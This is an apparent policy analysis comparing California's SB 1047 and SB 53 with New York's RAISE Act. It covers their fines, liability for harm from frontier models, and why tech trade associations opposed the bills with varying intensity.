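Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends just over $100 million on computation to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and publishes the model's weights. It has published a safety framework and followed it, and its tests found the risk acceptable. Someone outside the company then spends $20,000 fine-tuning a copy of the model on data about nerve agents, and uses that copy to make a weapon that kills 150 people. The company reports the attack to the state the day it finds out.

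Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a company for failing to take reasonable care or for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the final text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), a company's faithful use of its own protocol would have counted in its favor, but it could still have lost. A company that had been careful enough would have owed nothing under the act. Otherwise, it could have owed a fine of up to $10 million, damages with no stated limit and the state's legal costs. Punitive damages would have required proof of something worse than carelessness, such as malice or fraud.

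The company might have argued that a $20,000 modification did not make the copy a "covered model derivative", since fine-tuning counted only if it cost more than $10 million. But the definition also covered any copy of the model "combined with other software" and copies modified by means other than fine-tuning. An attacker who connected the model to laboratory software, or removed its safeguards by editing the weights directly, would have weakened the company's argument. The attorney general could also have avoided the question by arguing that the original model had materially enabled the deaths.

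Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the company would owe no penalty for the deaths, because it published its framework, followed it and reported in time. The victims' families could still sue for negligence, and the law might indirectly help them, because their lawyers could compare the company's published safety thresholds with its competitors'.

Under the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, the company could have faced penalties even if it had followed its own protocol. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million by arguing that publishing the weights created an unreasonable risk, or that the safeguards were not "appropriate". But the act did not provide for damages, and the company could have answered that the stranger's attack was not a probable consequence of its release. The company therefore had much less legal exposure than under SB 1047, although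 the two bills contained similar bans on release.

Under the amended act, the company would owe nothing if it reported within 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* imposes fines for much the same failures as SB 53.

The difference in damages matters far more than the difference in fines. For illustration, if a court had set damages at $5 million for each of 150 deaths, the total would have been $750 million, or 75 times the maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047. The bill did not specify whose losses the attorney general could recover. But an uncapped claim is hard to insure against or budget for, so a company could reasonably fear it even if it thought a disaster very unlikely.

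### The maximum fines compared

The next table gives the maximum fines for models that cost $100 million and $500 million in computation. Each cell lists the fine for a first violation, then for a later one. SB 1047 applied only above $100 million, so the first column assumes a model slightly over that threshold. The last column covers a developer that fails to publish a required document when nobody has been hurt and no danger is imminent.

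| Text | $100 million model | $500 million model | Missing document, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $10 million; $30 million | $50 million; $150 million | No fine |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as passed | $10 million; $30 million | $10 million; $30 million | $10 million; $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million; $3 million | $1 million; $3 million | $1 million; $3 million |

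For the $500 million model, SB 1047's fine for a first violation would have been 50 times SB 53's. SB 53's maximum fine is 1 percent of the training cost for the $100 million model and 0.2 percent for the $500 million model. A developer that broke several rules could owe more than these figures suggest, because SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations.

The last column shows the opposite pattern. The two disclosure laws fine developers for a missing document even when nobody is in danger. SB 1047 would not have done so, although a court could have ordered the developer to publish the document. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected to SB 53's penalties for paperwork errors, which the final version of the vetoed SB 1047 did not include.

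### Lighter exposure for harm

*Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Wiener said SB 53 moved away from liability and toward transparency. The June 2025 RAISE Act kept a ban on dangerous releases but allowed no damages, so if that change softened the opposition, the associations should have fought the RAISE Act hard, though perhaps a little less hard than SB 1047. They did fight it hard, and the duty they attacked most was not in SB 53.

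This explanation fits CCIA's behavior particularly well. It also fits CalChamber's, because CalChamber had said in January 2025 that it could accept safety frameworks that did not regulate the models themselves.

The size of the fine seems to have mattered less than what triggered it. The coalition adopted its "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53 while the penalty amount was still blank, and kept that position after legislators set the maximum at $10 million and after they cut it to $1 million. The associations also tolerated a law that made an ordinary mistake more expensive than SB 1047 would have, which suggests that their members worried more about a rare but ruinous lawsuit than about a likely fine they could afford.

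SB 53's lack of liability for harm may explain why three groups softened, but the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill outright. They objected to audits, to state regulation of a national industry, and to its focus on risks they considered speculative. Associations also choose arguments they expect to persuade legislators, so the space they gave to liability in their letters is imperfect evidence of how much they cared about it.

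### Duties the largest developers had already accepted

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as developers with similar approaches. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a defender of the RAISE Act said the bill held companies to "even less than what they promised".

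Familiar duties do not seem to have been enough to soften the associations' opposition. The June 2025 RAISE Act required familiar kinds of documents and reports, and a blog post, *RTFB the RAISE Act*, described it as "centrally a transparency bill", yet NetChoice argued that even the publishing requirement violated the First Amendment. Many of the safeguards in SB 1047 also resembled promises the same companies had made to the White House in 2023, but that did not make the associations any friendlier to the bill.

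Familiar duties probably reduced the objections of individual developers more than those of the trade associations. SB 53 lets a large developer rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons, so it isn't locked into its current practices. Complying therefore takes little extra work for a company that already publishes a framework. This matters less to the associations' other members, most of which have no frontier model and would not be covered.

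By 2025, disclosure also had supporters well outside the industry. Helen Toner of Georgetown University called transparency from frontier developers "one of the AI policy ideas with the most consensus behind it", in a comment that Ticong quoted. In a 2026 report for AEI, a free-market think tank, Bailey called mandated transparency "the right starting point". An association that wanted to defeat a disclosure bill could no longer assume that sympathetic experts would join it.

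### Where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta stood

Anthropic was more supportive of the bills than its competitors were. In August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. A year later the company endorsed SB 53 and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. But in June 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, said that Anthropic had no official position on New York's RAISE Act and criticized the bill's breadth and fines. The company first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

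OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Meta had warned lawmakers about the bill's effect on open models. OpenAI, Meta and Google were all absent from the committee's September 2025 lists for SB 53, though they could still rely on associations to argue for changes. In New York, Alphabet and Meta lobbied directly on the RAISE Act.

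Anthropic's support came too late to explain the softer position on SB 53. The coalition was already asking for amendments in July, and Anthropic announced its endorsement in September. As a TechNet member, Anthropic may have influenced that group privately before then, but this would not explain why CalChamber and CCIA softened their positions. The endorsement probably mattered more to legislators, who could respond to claims that the bill was unworkable by pointing to a company that would have to comply with it and wanted it passed.

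If company support explains the strength of opposition, the June 2025 RAISE Act should have met stronger opposition than SB 53, because Anthropic was criticizing the New York bill instead of endorsing it. It did, but Clark's complaint about fines means that Anthropic's position may itself have depended on how much exposure each bill created, in which case company support is not a separate explanation.

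### Concessions before the vote

The associations mostly did not soften their positions as legislators amended the bills, which is evidence against the idea that concessions weakened the opposition. CalChamber's coalition grew from eight organizations in March 2024 to 14 that September, after Wiener had removed the penalty of perjury and limited the fines. New York legislators dropped the audits and the contract clause from the RAISE Act, but CCIA still asked for a veto. The coalition's position on SB 53 was "oppose unless amended" both before and after the large concessions of September 5.

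Concessions did affect what the associations wrote. Their September 2025 letter thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements", and Tech:NYC welcomed the final RAISE Act. However, Tech:NYC made its statement on the day Hochul signed the act, when opposition could no longer change the outcome and the group lost nothing by thanking her.

The Assembly committee's staff said that legislators had narrowed SB 53 because of opposition, so the mild final text partly reflects the opponents' success. A researcher who compared only the final texts would see a mild law and a quiet industry, and might miss that the industry had helped to weaken the bill.

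### Two governors

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed experts to recommend an approach, and Wiener said he had written SB 53 to match their report. This gave the associations a reason to ask for changes instead of another veto, because Newsom could not easily reject a bill based on advice he had commissioned. In 2024 they had much better reason to hold out for a veto. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress predicted that Newsom would veto SB 1047, telling Pluribus News that the governor "really has an eye on the overall state economy".

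Hochul had made no such commitment when the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, so a veto was still possible. If the governors' positions explain how strongly the associations opposed each bill, opposition in Albany should have been strong whatever the bill contained, and it was. The possibility of a veto also explains why the associations kept lobbying Hochul until the end of the year.

Lighter legal exposure for harm would lead us to expect the same two results, so evidence from the New York bill can't distinguish between these explanations. The events of December 2025 can't either, because Hochul committed to signing a version of the act in the same agreement that removed the ban on dangerous releases.

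The coalition's letters are a small piece of evidence. In July 2025 the coalition argued mostly about whether SB 53 followed the experts' report, and quoted the report against the bill. The governor's commitment had clearly changed how the associations argued. It is less clear whether the commitment changed what they would accept, because CalChamber and its partners had offered to support a different kind of AI safety bill more than three weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and appointed the experts.

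### Allies in Congress and the universities

The campaign against SB 1047 drew on Pelosi, Lofgren, Khanna and other California Democrats in Congress, and on academic critics such as Fei-Fei Li. In 2025 Li helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, and the University of California supported the bill. The university had an interest in the outcome, because under SB 53 the state should try to place CalCompute there. Even so, the associations lost some of the people who had made their case sound less self-interested in 2024.

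This explanation accounts better for the opposition's effect than for its strength. Without Pelosi, CalChamber could still have registered outright opposition, but a veto would have been less likely, and a group that expects to lose may prefer to negotiate.

When New York's legislature took up the RAISE Act in June 2025, the associations had academic allies through the AI Alliance. They had no group of prominent Democrats in Congress comparable to the one in California, which should have discouraged them. They opposed the bill strongly anyway, so the support of prominent Democrats was evidently not necessary for an all-out campaign.

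### The federal route

Another possibility is that the associations and their members moved their effort to Washington. If Congress barred states from regulating AI, companies would not need to defeat bills in each state. SB 53, like SB 1047, has a clause that makes it inapplicable wherever federal law overrides it.

Technology companies spent heavily on lobbying in Washington. *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* (Minkin, 2025), an analysis for the advocacy group Issue One, put federal lobbying by eight large technology and AI companies at $36 million in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering a long ban on state AI rules. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*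 (2026). Some of the fastest growth came from Anthropic, which supported SB 53, so the totals measure interest in AI policy rather than opposition to state laws.

The dates don't fit the theory that the associations softened their opposition because they expected federal preemption. They had the most reason to ignore a state bill and wait in May and June 2025, when the proposed federal ban on state AI laws was still before Congress. Instead they wrote to Albany and asked Hochul for a veto. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The coalition sent its milder letter on SB 53 eleven days later, when preemption had failed for the time being and opposing the California bill should have become more important.

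President Trump's December order against state AI laws reopened the federal route to blocking them, but Newsom had already signed SB 53. In New York, the federal and state campaigns peaked together. Federal AI lobbying reached a record in the same quarter that technology groups were pressing Hochul to reject the RAISE Act, and companies this large can pay for both campaigns at once.

Some money also went into elections. Tech Oversight Project (2025), which organized support for the RAISE Act, counted the super PAC Leading the Future among the act's opponents. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Tech Oversight Project wrote that Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily on advertisements attacking Democrats. This description is hostile, but if it is right about the strategy,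 lobbying reports alone would understate the pressure on legislators who sponsor such bills.

### The case against the premise

The claim that opposition to disclosure was weaker depends heavily on CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. The September 2025 list for SB 53 had five outright opponents, up from two in July, and four groups asking for amendments. Some of the new opponents had objected to audits that legislators had just removed from the bill. But the objections of Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance went well beyond audits, and would apply to almost any law about frontier models.

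The RAISE Act poses a different problem for the premise. Its supporters presented it as a disclosure bill, yet it drew veto requests, paid advertising and a long campaign aimed at the governor. One possible reply is that the June text was really a liability bill because it banned dangerous releases. That is partly right, but the argument risks becoming circular if only bills the associations tolerated count as disclosure bills.

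Three bills, or four texts, are also too few to hold the other differences constant. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in its penalties, duties, academic supporters, backing from Anthropic and the governor's commitments. The RAISE Act differed from both in its state, its governor and how New York records opposition. Exposure for harm and the governors' commitments both fit the pattern, and the associations could have been responding to either.

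The order of the bills also mattered. When Wiener wrote SB 53, he had the veto message, the experts' report and a year of the associations' letters to work from, and he left out most of what the associations had attacked. Hochul could then copy SB 53. If Wiener had introduced SB 53 first, in 2024, the coalition might have called it an unworkable burden on an industry that needed federal rules, and offered to negotiate only on the next bill.
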